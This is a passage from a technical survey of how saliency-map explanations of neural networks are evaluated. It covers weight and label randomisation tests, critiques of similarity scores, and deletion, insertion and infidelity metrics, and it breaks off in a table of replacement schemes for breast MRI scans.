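Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel, also showed no change. This is odd because the Grad-CAM map did change. In the published NIPS reviews of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a referee suspected an error because the submitted paper's Guided Grad-CAM pictures looked identical to the guided backpropagation pictures beside them, even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero and the product should have been too. The published version still reports no change, so the result for Guided Grad-CAM is less secure than the one for guided backpropagation, which also has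 theoretical support.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found a rank correlation near zero after randomising only the last layer. Every method that leaves the ordinary backward pass unchanged was sensitive to the weights. Infidelity rose markedly from the second or third randomised layer onwards, but max-sensitivity, the usual measure of stability, hardly changed as the network lost its training.

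### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) derived the behaviour of guided backpropagation for a network with random weights and a single convolutional layer. The network applies many random filters w₁, w₂, … to each image patch y, and each filter is followed by a ReLU. The ReLU of filter i is on if wᵢ · y is positive, so every filter that is on has a positive component along y, and the average of these filters points in the direction of y.

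The map's contribution from this patch is a weighted sum of the active filters,

Σ h(Vᵢ) · wᵢ, over all i with wᵢ · y > 0,

where Vᵢ is the random weight that connects filter i to the class score. For the ordinary gradient, h(V) = V. These weights are negative as often as positive, so the filters largely cancel and the map looks like noise. For guided backpropagation, h(V) = max(0, V), so no filter enters with a negative sign. The sum then resembles the patch itself, and all the patches together approximately reproduce the input image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

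The approximation improves with more filters, and it needs fewer if each covers only a small patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters reproduced a photograph of a cat better than a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

The derivation does not apply directly to trained weights, so Nie and colleagues also examined VGG-16, a deeper image network, with some layers trained and others random. When all the weights were random, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the photograph. Training the convolutional layers removed much of the background from the map, but training the fully connected layers, which combine the detected patterns into class scores, made almost no difference. So in this network, guided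 backpropagation depends on some of the learned weights, but hardly at all on those that distinguish one class from another.

Nie and colleagues confirmed this on 10,000 ImageNet images by comparing the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The average distance between the maps was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation, in both the trained and the random network.

### Edges without an edge-seeking network

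An edge detector marks places where brightness changes sharply. It uses no model or training data, but Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some attribution maps. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods least sensitive to the weights.

They explain the resemblance with a very small network. It applies one 3 by 3 filter w at every position of a grey image x, passes each response through a ReLU, and adds up the results:

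l(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ).

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the ReLU at position (i, j) is on and 0 if it is off. Away from the border, the gradient is

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ, with k and l running over −1, 0 and 1.

The filter weights are the same everywhere, so the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform area, all nine are in the same state and the gradient is constant. Near an edge, some may be on and others off, which changes the gradient.

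A single row of pixels is enough to show this. Let the row be (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9), with an edge in the middle, and let the filter subtract twice each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. The responses at the four inner pixels are −0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.9, so only the two ReLUs at the edge are on. The gradient map is (0, −2, −2, 1, 1, 0), which marks the edge even though nobody trained the filter to find one.

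The edge does not appear if all of a filter's weights are positive, because every ReLU then stays on, but nine random weights rarely have the same sign. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that a similar principle may apply to deeper networks.

One NIPS referee objected that a network with one convolutional layer is essentially a combination of edge detection and local pooling, so edges in its map may correctly describe what it computes. Another pointed out that trained networks process edges too. Both objections are sound, so a map's resemblance to the output of an edge detector is not by itself evidence against the map. The stronger evidence against guided backpropagation is that its maps stay the same when the weights change. A viewer would not notice this, because an outline of the object looks sensible either way.

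### The effect of multiplying by the input

For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the image remains visible for a simpler reason. In the linear model f(x) = w · x, the gradient map is w, which looks like white noise when the weights are random. Integrated Gradients with baseline x′ gives

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · wᵢ.

With a black baseline, this is the image multiplied by noise. Bright pixels tend to have large scores and black pixels always score zero, so a person can still make out the picture.

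(Adebayo and colleagues obtain half this value, because their algebra puts an additional factor α inside the integral. The gradient of a linear function is w at every point of the path, so the definition given by Sundararajan and colleagues has no factor of one half, and including it would break completeness. The slip does not affect the argument, since halving all the scores leaves their order unchanged.)

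Adebayo and colleagues tested the effect on photographs by multiplying the same ImageNet image by two unrelated random vectors. The products remained similar even when the vectors differed drastically. Methods that approximate gradient times input may therefore return mostly the image when the gradient looks noisy.

On MNIST the effect is strong enough to distort the measurement. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a workshop paper that preceded the sanity checks, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared only absolute scores and concluded that random and trained networks produce similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* that this result was largely an artefact. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black, so with a black baseline the maps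 of any two networks are both zero at all those pixels.

A short calculation shows how much the shared zeros matter. If two maps are zero at the same fraction p of the pixels and have unrelated positive scores everywhere else, their rank correlation is approximately

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²).

The absolute correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80 per cent are. Two maps can therefore have an absolute correlation close to 1 even if their scores on the digit itself are unrelated.

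When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, randomising the output layer sharply reduced the absolute correlation, but only to about 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to multiplying by the input, since multiplying the same digits by pairs of random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424. With the signs restored, the correlation over all pixels fell to 0.0. They recommend showing positive and negative scores in separate colours, but add that their analysis does not establish that such maps are trustworthy. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues also reports signed correlations, so its result for Integrated Gradients is mixed rather than a plain failure.

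### Shuffling the labels

The data randomisation test trains a new network on the original images with permuted labels, so that a picture of a 7 may carry the label 2. Because the labels are now unrelated to the images, the network can fit the training data only by memorising the labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained their small networks this way on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST until training accuracy exceeded 95 per cent, while accuracy on new images stayed at chance. They then compared these networks' maps with those of normally trained networks for the same test images.

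An explanation of how images relate to labels should differ between a network trained on the true labels and one trained on random labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the map stays the same when a network is trained on these diagnoses, it cannot have explained how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

The gradient maps changed substantially, with or without SmoothGrad, and the Grad-CAM maps changed and became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation changed visibly this time, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients changed mainly in their signs, and the shape of the digit remained clear. An analyst who only looked at these maps could mistake them for explanations of a network that had learned to read digits.

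This test is harder to interpret than the one with random weights. A NIPS referee noted that the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorise the image. In that case, a faithful map could look similar for both networks. A change in the map also need not come from the labels, since two networks trained on correct labels from different starting weights may have somewhat different maps.

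### What a failure rules out

Debugging a network requires a map that depends on what the network has learned. If a method gives the same map after that learning is gone, one can rule it out for debugging without knowing the correct map. More generally, Adebayo and colleagues state that if a task requires a method to respond to some change in the model or the data, and the method does not, one can reject it for that task.

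A map that explains what the network has learned must be sensitive to the weights and labels, but a map can be sensitive to both without explaining anything. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and colour each pixel accordingly. Its maps would change completely whenever the weights changed, so it would pass both tests, yet the maps would contain no information about which pixels matter. One of the referees wrote that the checks "can't identify really good explanations, only bad ones". Researchers still apply them to new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the cascading version on a network that analyses images patch by patch, and the network's maps varied greatly once all the blocks were random.

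Failing such a test disqualifies a method only for tasks that depend on the learned weights or the labels. Even in an untrained network, the architecture determines much of how the network processes an image. The workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues cites an experiment by Alain and Bengio in which features from a randomly initialised convolutional network led to a test error of only 2 per cent on MNIST. A map that ignores the weights may still reflect this influence, but it is then suitable only for tasks where knowledge of the architecture alone is enough.

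## What passing or failing a randomisation test shows

A randomisation test compares a method's maps before and after random weights replace the trained ones. If the maps are similar, the usual conclusion is that the method does not depend on what the network has learned, though the similarity can have other causes. A large difference between the maps is not always evidence for the method.

### When the label is the only object in the image

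When an image contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, a trained network has to use the digit, and a network with random weights also responds to it. An explanation method that highlights the digit for both networks describes both correctly, yet it fails the randomisation test.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this could explain some of the failures Adebayo and colleagues reported. They suspect a similar effect on ImageNet, where a photograph often shows one centred object that also determines the label.

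They present the problem as a causal graph with four variables: the task, the image, the model (trained or random) and the map. Arrows run from the image and the model to the map, since both determine it. Arrows also run from the task to the model, which learns the task, and to the image, which comes from the task's data. The model and the map are therefore also connected by a "back-door" path through the task and the image, and this path could distort an estimate of the model's effect on the map. To remove the distortion, Yona and Greenfeld compare the maps within each task and average over the tasks from which the image could have come:

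effect(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x),

where S(x; M) is the map of image x for model M, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network.

Yona and Greenfeld are right that a result on one task may not hold on another, though their term for this problem, "confounding", is arguably wrong. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from the trained and randomised networks for the same image, so the image can't confound the comparison. But the effect of training on the map still depends on what the network was trained to do, which statisticians call effect modification.

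They designed tasks in which a trained network can ignore something that a random network responds to. For the first task, they took half of the MNIST digits, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. The trained network's guided backpropagation map of a complete digit looked clearly different from the random network's.

If the new task and ordinary digit recognition are equally likely, a complete digit comes from ordinary recognition with probability 2/3, because the new task shows complete digits only half the time. So even if the map does not change under ordinary recognition, the average effect is one third of the change under the new task. A map therefore passes if it changes on even one task.

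In the second experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify which shape was added, if any, and another to identify the digit, each to 99 per cent accuracy. For the same image, guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

The third experiment used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One photograph came from a group of classes that included espresso and banana, the other from a group that included baboon and payphone, and only the first determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet-18, a common image network, to about 77 per cent accuracy on these pairs. In their example, its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and the network before fine-tuning highlighted both photographs. The plain gradient also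 passed all these tests.

The evidence consists of example maps compared by eye, but it is enough to refute the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights. The earlier failure on ordinary photographs still stands. Nie and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation depends on the trained convolutional layers but hardly at all on the layers that distinguish the classes. The new tasks probably train the convolutional layers to suppress the irrelevant object, which would explain why guided backpropagation passes. The digit-and-shape maps also come from two different networks, so they do not show that guided backpropagation can distinguish two classes within one network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between the methods, since both pass.

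### Noise lowers the similarity score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, used three ImageNet networks and 1,000 images and found that randomisation tests and occlusion tests rank explanation methods very differently. In the randomisation test, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did poorly compared with the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The occlusion test replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured the drop in the model's output. On this test, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly did better than the three gradient methods.

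Several of the researchers helped invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome. They also concede that occlusion produces partly implausible images and that its results depend on how one alters the image. Even so, the two rankings differ too much for both to be rankings of faithfulness.

Part of their explanation concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM). Its first factor, for brightness, is never larger than 1 in absolute value. Its second factor, for contrast and pattern, is

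(2σ_AB + c₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two windows at the same position in the two maps and σ_AB is their covariance. Binder and colleagues assume that the covariance σ_AB is zero or positive. The second factor is then smallest when σ_AB = 0, which is the expected value for two unrelated patterns of noise. The minimum of the absolute SSIM is therefore at most

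c₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂).

For maps scaled from 0 to 1, c₂ is usually 0.0009. If each window has a variance of 0.04, the bound is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. A map of random noise would therefore score close to zero, which is an almost perfect result, although negative covariances could in principle produce a lower value. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for Spearman rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalised maps.

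A method does not have to be pure noise to benefit. Suppose that randomising the weights leaves the meaningful part of a map unchanged, with variance 1, and that the method adds noise of variance v that differs from network to network. The correlation between the two maps is then

1 / (1 + v).

The correlation is 1 without noise and 0.1 with v = 9. The noisy method appears far more sensitive to the weights, although the meaningful part of the map stayed the same in both cases.

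The gradients of deep ReLU networks fluctuate much like noise, which could explain why gradient methods do well in the randomisation test. But a low similarity score does not prove that noise is the cause, since a perfectly faithful method might also produce two unrelated maps if the two networks used unrelated features.

How one processes the maps before comparing them also affects the result. Integrated Gradients, for instance, passes on MNIST if one keeps the signs of its scores. Sundararajan and Taly found that these scores add up to nearly zero once the weights are random, because the network's score for the original class collapses and completeness ties the sum to that score. A heatmap that stretches every map to the full range of colours hides this change. Binder and colleagues object to dividing a map by its largest score because the result then depends heavily on one extreme pixel.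 They divide by the root mean square of all the scores instead.

Researchers can also design a method to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) starts from gradient times input and computes a map for every class. It keeps a pixel's positive score for the chosen class only if no other class has a higher score at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. It sets all other pixels to zero.

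In a random network, each of k classes is equally likely to win a pixel, so the pixel keeps its score with probability 1/k. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about one pixel in a thousand keeps its score, and the map is almost blank. In a trained network, the predicted class scores much higher than the others, and by Gupta and Arora's analysis enough of its pixels keep their scores to leave a useful map. Because the rule itself blanks the maps of random networks, passing the test does not show that the pixels kept in a trained network are the right ones, although comparing classes may well remove irrelevant pixels.

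### What a randomised network keeps

The third objection is that randomising a network from the output downwards leaves part of its behaviour intact. At any stage before the last, one can write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x)),

where φ contains the layers that still have their trained weights and g contains the random ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, then f cannot respond to it either, whatever the weights in g. A faithful method should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more similar.

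Binder and colleagues illustrated this with VGG-16 by keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomising the rest with five different seeds. In the LRP maps, the outline of a fish and the ball and flagstick on a golf green stood out before and after randomisation, while the surface of a lake and the grass stayed irrelevant. The lake and grass also had low scores when the researchers explained the output of the twelfth layer directly, so the pattern came at least partly from the trained layers.

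Binder and colleagues' second argument applies to networks with skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer and add it to that layer's output. Suppose the copied signal contributes 5 to a class score and the layer contributes 1. If random weights change the 1 to −1, the score falls only from 6 to 4, because the copied signal still contributes 5. A faithful map should therefore change only a little. When they randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new scores for the 1,000 classes were strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map also stayed largely the same, and only the weaker part that passed through the randomised layer changed much.

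The third argument also applies to networks without skip connections. Suppose a unit with random weights receives n_L large activations and n_S small ones, and each large activation is at least K times every small one. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large activations contribute a positive total, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

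½ − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(n_L/n_S)).

For groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3 per cent. With nine times as many small activations as large ones, it is about 9 per cent. So regions with high activations in the last trained layer tend to dominate the output even when everything above that layer is random. The theorem covers a single unit, and the evidence for whole networks is empirical.

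Adebayo and colleagues had similarly conjectured in their workshop paper that the lower layers dominate the maps and that the architecture strongly influences what those layers learn.

However, preserved lower layers cannot explain a failure when all the weights are random. Any remaining similarity must come from the image, the architecture or the attribution method. The strongest evidence against guided backpropagation, such as the bone X-ray map, comes from fully randomised networks.

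Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the model's behaviour does. They think the similarity score can at most show whether randomisation affected the map. It should not be used to rank two methods that both pass, they argue, because the one whose map changes more may just be noisier. They also doubt that a test on an implausible, partly random network measures anything of practical importance about the trained one. This doubt seems too strong, because a map is useless for debugging unless it depends on the learned weights.

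### The smoothed and entropy-based tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two modified tests. They randomise the network from the input upwards, or compare the maps only after randomising the whole network, to avoid preserving the lower layers.

The smoothed test reduces noise before it compares the maps. It adds N different samples of random noise η₁, …, η_N to the input, computes a map for each copy, and averages them separately for the trained network f and the randomised network f̂:

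q = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ a(x + ηᵢ; f), (1/N) Σᵢ a(x + ηᵢ; f̂) ),

where a is the attribution method and ρ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. A low q is better, as in the original test. The results changed little beyond N = 50, which is the value that Hedström and colleagues recommend.

Smoothing raised the similarity considerably for the gradient and SmoothGrad, but hardly at all for guided backpropagation and one variant of LRP. This would be expected if noise had been lowering the gradient methods' similarity and so improving their test results. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two of the seven methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise explains only about a tenth of the gap, or averaging 50 maps leaves much of the noise in place.

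The smoothed test also has a conceptual problem. It removes noise that a method's users would see, so its score may not describe the maps they get. SmoothGrad already averages over noisy inputs, which makes it hard to distinguish from the plain gradient in this test.

The entropy-based test does without a similarity measure. It sorts the scores of a map into B bins and calculates the entropy

ξ(a) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

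where pᵢ is the proportion of scores in bin i. The result of the test is the relative increase in entropy after all the weights have been randomised:

q = (ξ(â) − ξ(a)) / ξ(a),

where a is now the original map and â the map for the random network. Suppose that a map of 16 pixels has 8, 4, 2 and 2 scores in four bins. Its entropy is 1.75 bits. If the random network's map has four scores in each bin, the entropy is 2 bits and q = 0.25/1.75, or about 0.14. A higher value is better, on the assumption that a random network's output contains less information and its map should therefore be more disordered.

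The histogram does not record where the scores are. If the highlighted area moved from a bird to the sky but the scores kept the same distribution, q would still be 0. The test therefore measures something rather different from sensitivity to the weights. A map that is already noisy also cannot become much more disordered, so the entropy-based test may penalise noise, which the original test rewarded.

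Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet, and on a small network with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method was best on all four tasks. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of their order in the original test. As a control, they included a method that assigns random scores. It consistently ranked lower than in the original test, as it should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP ranked below it by a small margin.

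They also scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1, based on whether its results stayed stable when the input or model was disturbed slightly and changed when the disturbance was severe. Across 16 combinations of task and attribution methods, the entropy-based test scored highest nine times and the smoothed test seven times. The original test never scored highest, but the differences were often small compared with their variability. It scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the entropy-based test between 0.55 and 0.74.

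All the attribution methods showed some change when the weights were randomised, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all of them pass the yes-or-no test. Adebayo and colleagues had concluded that guided backpropagation fails, because they saw no change. Without an agreed threshold, even the yes-or-no result depends on the measure and the experimenter.

### Text models and object detectors

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* reports that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images. Its text model was BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative. The paper compares Integrated Gradients with a version that leaves out the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). On images, omitting it reduced the SSIM by almost half. On text, the median cosine similarity between the original and randomised maps was close to zero with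 or without the factor.

The paper's explanation is that a language network represents each word as a long list of numbers, without visible structure such as an object's outline. A word's score is the sum over this list, and the positive and negative terms largely cancel. The contrast with images may also come partly from the measures, since cosine similarity takes signs into account and rank correlation fell to near zero on images too.

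An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a photograph and names them, so a map can be computed for a class score or for the position of one side of a box. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. They rated the changes in 15 random detections by eye, using criteria such as whether the randomised map resembled the output of an edge detector. EfficientDet-D0 received the highest possible rating, 7, with every method, and SSD received 5. Faster R-CNN received 5 with Integrated Gradients but 1 with guided backpropagation.

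Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. The result for EfficientDet-D0 is weaker evidence than it looks, because this detector has no ReLUs. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass only at ReLUs, so on this detector it is identical to the plain gradient, and its pass is not evidence about guided backpropagation in other networks.

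The randomised maps for Faster R-CNN contained a checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM for guided backpropagation even though the pattern had shifted across the image. The paper says all the methods pass, because the maps changed, but it also describes Faster R-CNN as failing.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also trained an SSD detector on images of marine debris with random labels and distorted bounding boxes. Every explanation method's maps differed from those for the correctly trained detector, but for some objects only the texture and the strength of the scores changed. They therefore suggest testing each class separately.

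### Random networks as a control for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have also used random networks to check the scores they give to other kinds of explanation. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, each meant to represent a recognisable concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A second language model described each feature, and the description was scored by how accurately the model could use it to predict where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were about as high for the random copies as for the trained models. But the random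 copies' features tended to respond to only one or a few words or word fragments and, unlike those of the trained models, did not become more abstract in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that the score is insufficient evidence of learned computation, but they do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These autoencoders had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

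## Removing features and measuring the change in output

The removal test checks directly whether the parts of the input that a map highlights matter more to the prediction than the others, whereas randomising the network's weights can show only whether the map depends on what the network has learned. The removal test overwrites parts of the input in order of their scores and records how the network's output changes. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly when the highest-scoring parts are overwritten first and slowly when the lowest-scoring parts are overwritten first.

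### The procedure

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the test in general form. For one image x and one map, it runs as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches and give each patch a score from the map, such as the sum of the scores of its pixels.
2. Rank the patches by score. The order "most relevant first" (MoRF) starts with the highest score, and "least relevant first" (LeRF) starts with the lowest.
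3. Record the network's score for the predicted class on the intact image.
4. Overwrite the first patch with a replacement value, such as grey, and record the class score again. Leave that patch overwritten and move on to the next, until all the patches or a fixed number of them are gone.
5. Summarise the resulting curve in one number and average it over many images.

Samek and colleagues overwrote the 100 highest-ranked squares of 9 by 9 pixels, which covered 15.7 per cent of the image, with random values. They repeated this ten times because the values were random. On 5,040 photographs from each of three collections, the class score fell most when layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) ranked the squares. Deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, came second and the gradient third. All five researchers had co-written the paper that introduced LRP. They argue that the test does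 not favour their method, because it uses only the ranking of the squares and not the conservation rule that LRP is based on.

### One curve and its summary scores

Samek and colleagues summarise the MoRF curve by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop from the score of the intact image:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k from 0 to L,

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image with k patches overwritten and L is the number of steps. A higher value is better.

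*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defines the deletion score as the area under the same curve, with the fraction of removed pixels on the horizontal axis. A lower value is better. The paper also defines an insertion score, which is the area under the curve produced by starting from a blank or blurred image and restoring the highest-scoring pixels first. For this score, a higher value is better.

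*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) removes patches in two orders, most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF). The degradation score is the area between the two resulting curves, and higher is better.

An image with four patches is enough to compare these scores. Suppose the class score is 0.9 for the intact image and changes as follows:

| Patches overwritten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
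|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| LeRF | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both curves end at 0.1, because all four patches are gone by then. The AOPC is

(0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8)/5 = 0.5.

For the deletion score, join the MoRF points with straight lines. Each quarter of the horizontal axis then contributes the average of its two ends, and the area is

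(0.7 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.15)/4 = 0.375.

The same calculation for the gap gives a degradation score of

(0.2 + 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.2)/4 = 0.325.

If insertion uses the same replacement value as deletion, it produces the same images as LeRF in reverse order. The class score then rises from 0.1 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and the insertion score is 0.7. Insertion minus deletion is 0.7 − 0.375 = 0.325, which equals the degradation score.

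Conventions for computing the deletion score differ slightly between papers. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) averages the outputs after each removal and leaves out the intact image, which gives a score of 0.275 for the same curve. The difference shrinks as the number of steps grows. When the test runs until every patch is gone, the two ends of the curve are the same for every map, so the choice of convention does not affect the ranking of maps, and the AOPC and the deletion score rank them identically. A deletion score of 0.3 from one paper is comparable with a score of 0.4 from another only if the model, the images, the steps and the replacement value all match.

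### Infidelity

The scores so far depend only on the order of the patches. A map with the scores (4, 3, 2, 1) and a map with (100, 3, 2, 1) produce the same curve, although the second one attributes almost the whole prediction to a single patch. Infidelity, the measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed, also takes the size of the scores into account. It compares the change in output that a map predicts with the change that actually occurs:

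INFD = average over I of [Σᵢ Iᵢaᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²,

where I is a random perturbation that the test subtracts from the input and a is the map. A lower value is better. The formula treats aᵢ as the change in output per unit of feature i.

Much depends on the choice of I, as with the function of two marks on a scan, f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂). At the input (1, 1), removing either mark alone leaves the output at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. At this input, the gradient map is (0, 0) and the Integrated Gradients map is (0.5, 0.5).

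If the perturbations remove one mark at a time, the gradient map predicts the change in output exactly and has an infidelity of 0, while the Integrated Gradients map has 0.25. If they always remove both marks, the Integrated Gradients map has an infidelity of 0 and the gradient map has 1. If removing the first mark, the second mark or both is equally likely, the infidelity is 1/3 for the gradient map and 1/6 for Integrated Gradients, but the map (1/3, 1/3) has a lower infidelity than either, at 1/9.

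Yeh and colleagues regard infidelity's dependence on the choice of perturbations as a strength, and show that many existing methods are optimal for infidelity under particular perturbations. This dependence also means that the choice of perturbations largely determines which method scores best. Infidelity is therefore most useful when the perturbation represents a change that the user cares about, such as the failure of one sensor.

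The removal curves are circular in a similar way. If the test uses the same patches and replacement value as an occlusion map, no other map can produce a larger first drop under MoRF, because occlusion ranks patches by how much the output drops when each one is replaced.

### Damage and lost information

The main objection to removal tests is that an overwritten image is usually out of distribution. Training did not include photographs with grey squares, so it did not determine how the network should respond to them. The class score may fall because the network has lost information it relied on, or because the overwriting itself disrupts the prediction, and the curve does not separate the two causes.

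Suppose a grey square lowers the class score by 0.3 wherever it is placed on a photograph of a dog, and covering the dog's face lowers it by a further 0.1. Three quarters of the drop at the face would then come from the square itself rather than from hiding the face. If the square's own effect were the same everywhere, ranking patches by the drop in score would still put them in the right order. But that effect may be larger in some places than in others, and the test would then favour a map that highlights those places.

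Integrated Gradients may look more faithful in removal tests than it is. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared methods on two common image networks and found that the curve for Integrated Gradients fell by far the fastest at first and then stagnated. Based on the first few steps alone, it would have looked like the most faithful method. The review connects this pattern with adversarial examples, in which small changes to pixels mislead a network without removing much of the content. Occlusion and LRP did not have this problem.

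Researchers have tried many replacement values to limit the damage, and each has a side effect.

| Replacement | What takes the patch's place | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Grey, black or white | Sharp-edged shapes that resemble objects |
| Noise | Random pixel values | A texture that real photographs lack |
| Blur | A blurred copy of the patch | Colour and coarse shape remain visible |
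| Another photograph | The same area of a training image | Evidence for a different class |
| Inpainting | A guess based on the surrounding pixels | The guess may restore the removed object |
| Attention masking | Nothing, since the network skips the patch | Available only for transformers |

According to Mucsányi and colleagues, the most common replacement for removed pixels in photographs is grey, the average colour of the data set. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a constant background can create false evidence. If the first region restored to a blank canvas is oval, the network may take it for a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they keep a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. They describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible.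 That aim is a questionable reason for choosing a replacement, because a value that makes the output fall faster for every map may only be damaging the image more.

People also cannot tell by looking at an overwritten image how badly it will affect a network. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compares two copies of the image network ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. With grey patches, the standard copy soon lost confidence in the correct class. The other copy, whose training had included heavily altered images, still predicted the class confidently when most of the image was gone. Blücher and colleagues conclude that this copy had learned to ignore uniform patches. This suggests training the network on overwritten images before testing it, although the results then apply to the retrained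 network, not the original.

### Four replacement schemes on breast MRI scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the replacement matters in a medical setting. They used a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and passes information between them using attention weights. Their dataset had 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained the model on 792 scans and tested it on 116.

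Two of the study's seven methods, last-layer attention and attention rollout, use only the attention weights. Rollout combines these weights across all layers. The other five (Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR) also use the gradient of a class score. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations by gradients at each position, without first averaging the gradients.

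Poolpol and colleagues tested the five gradient methods with four replacement schemes. The scans were standardised, so that 0 was the average brightness and 1 was one standard deviation above it. "Black" patches had the value −10 and "white" patches the value 10, both outside the range of any test image. A third scheme used the lowest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the transformer's attention calculation, so that no other patch could draw information from it. The test removed 5 per cent of the patches at each step, and the deletion scores were as follows, with lower values better:

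| Order of removal | Black | Lowest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
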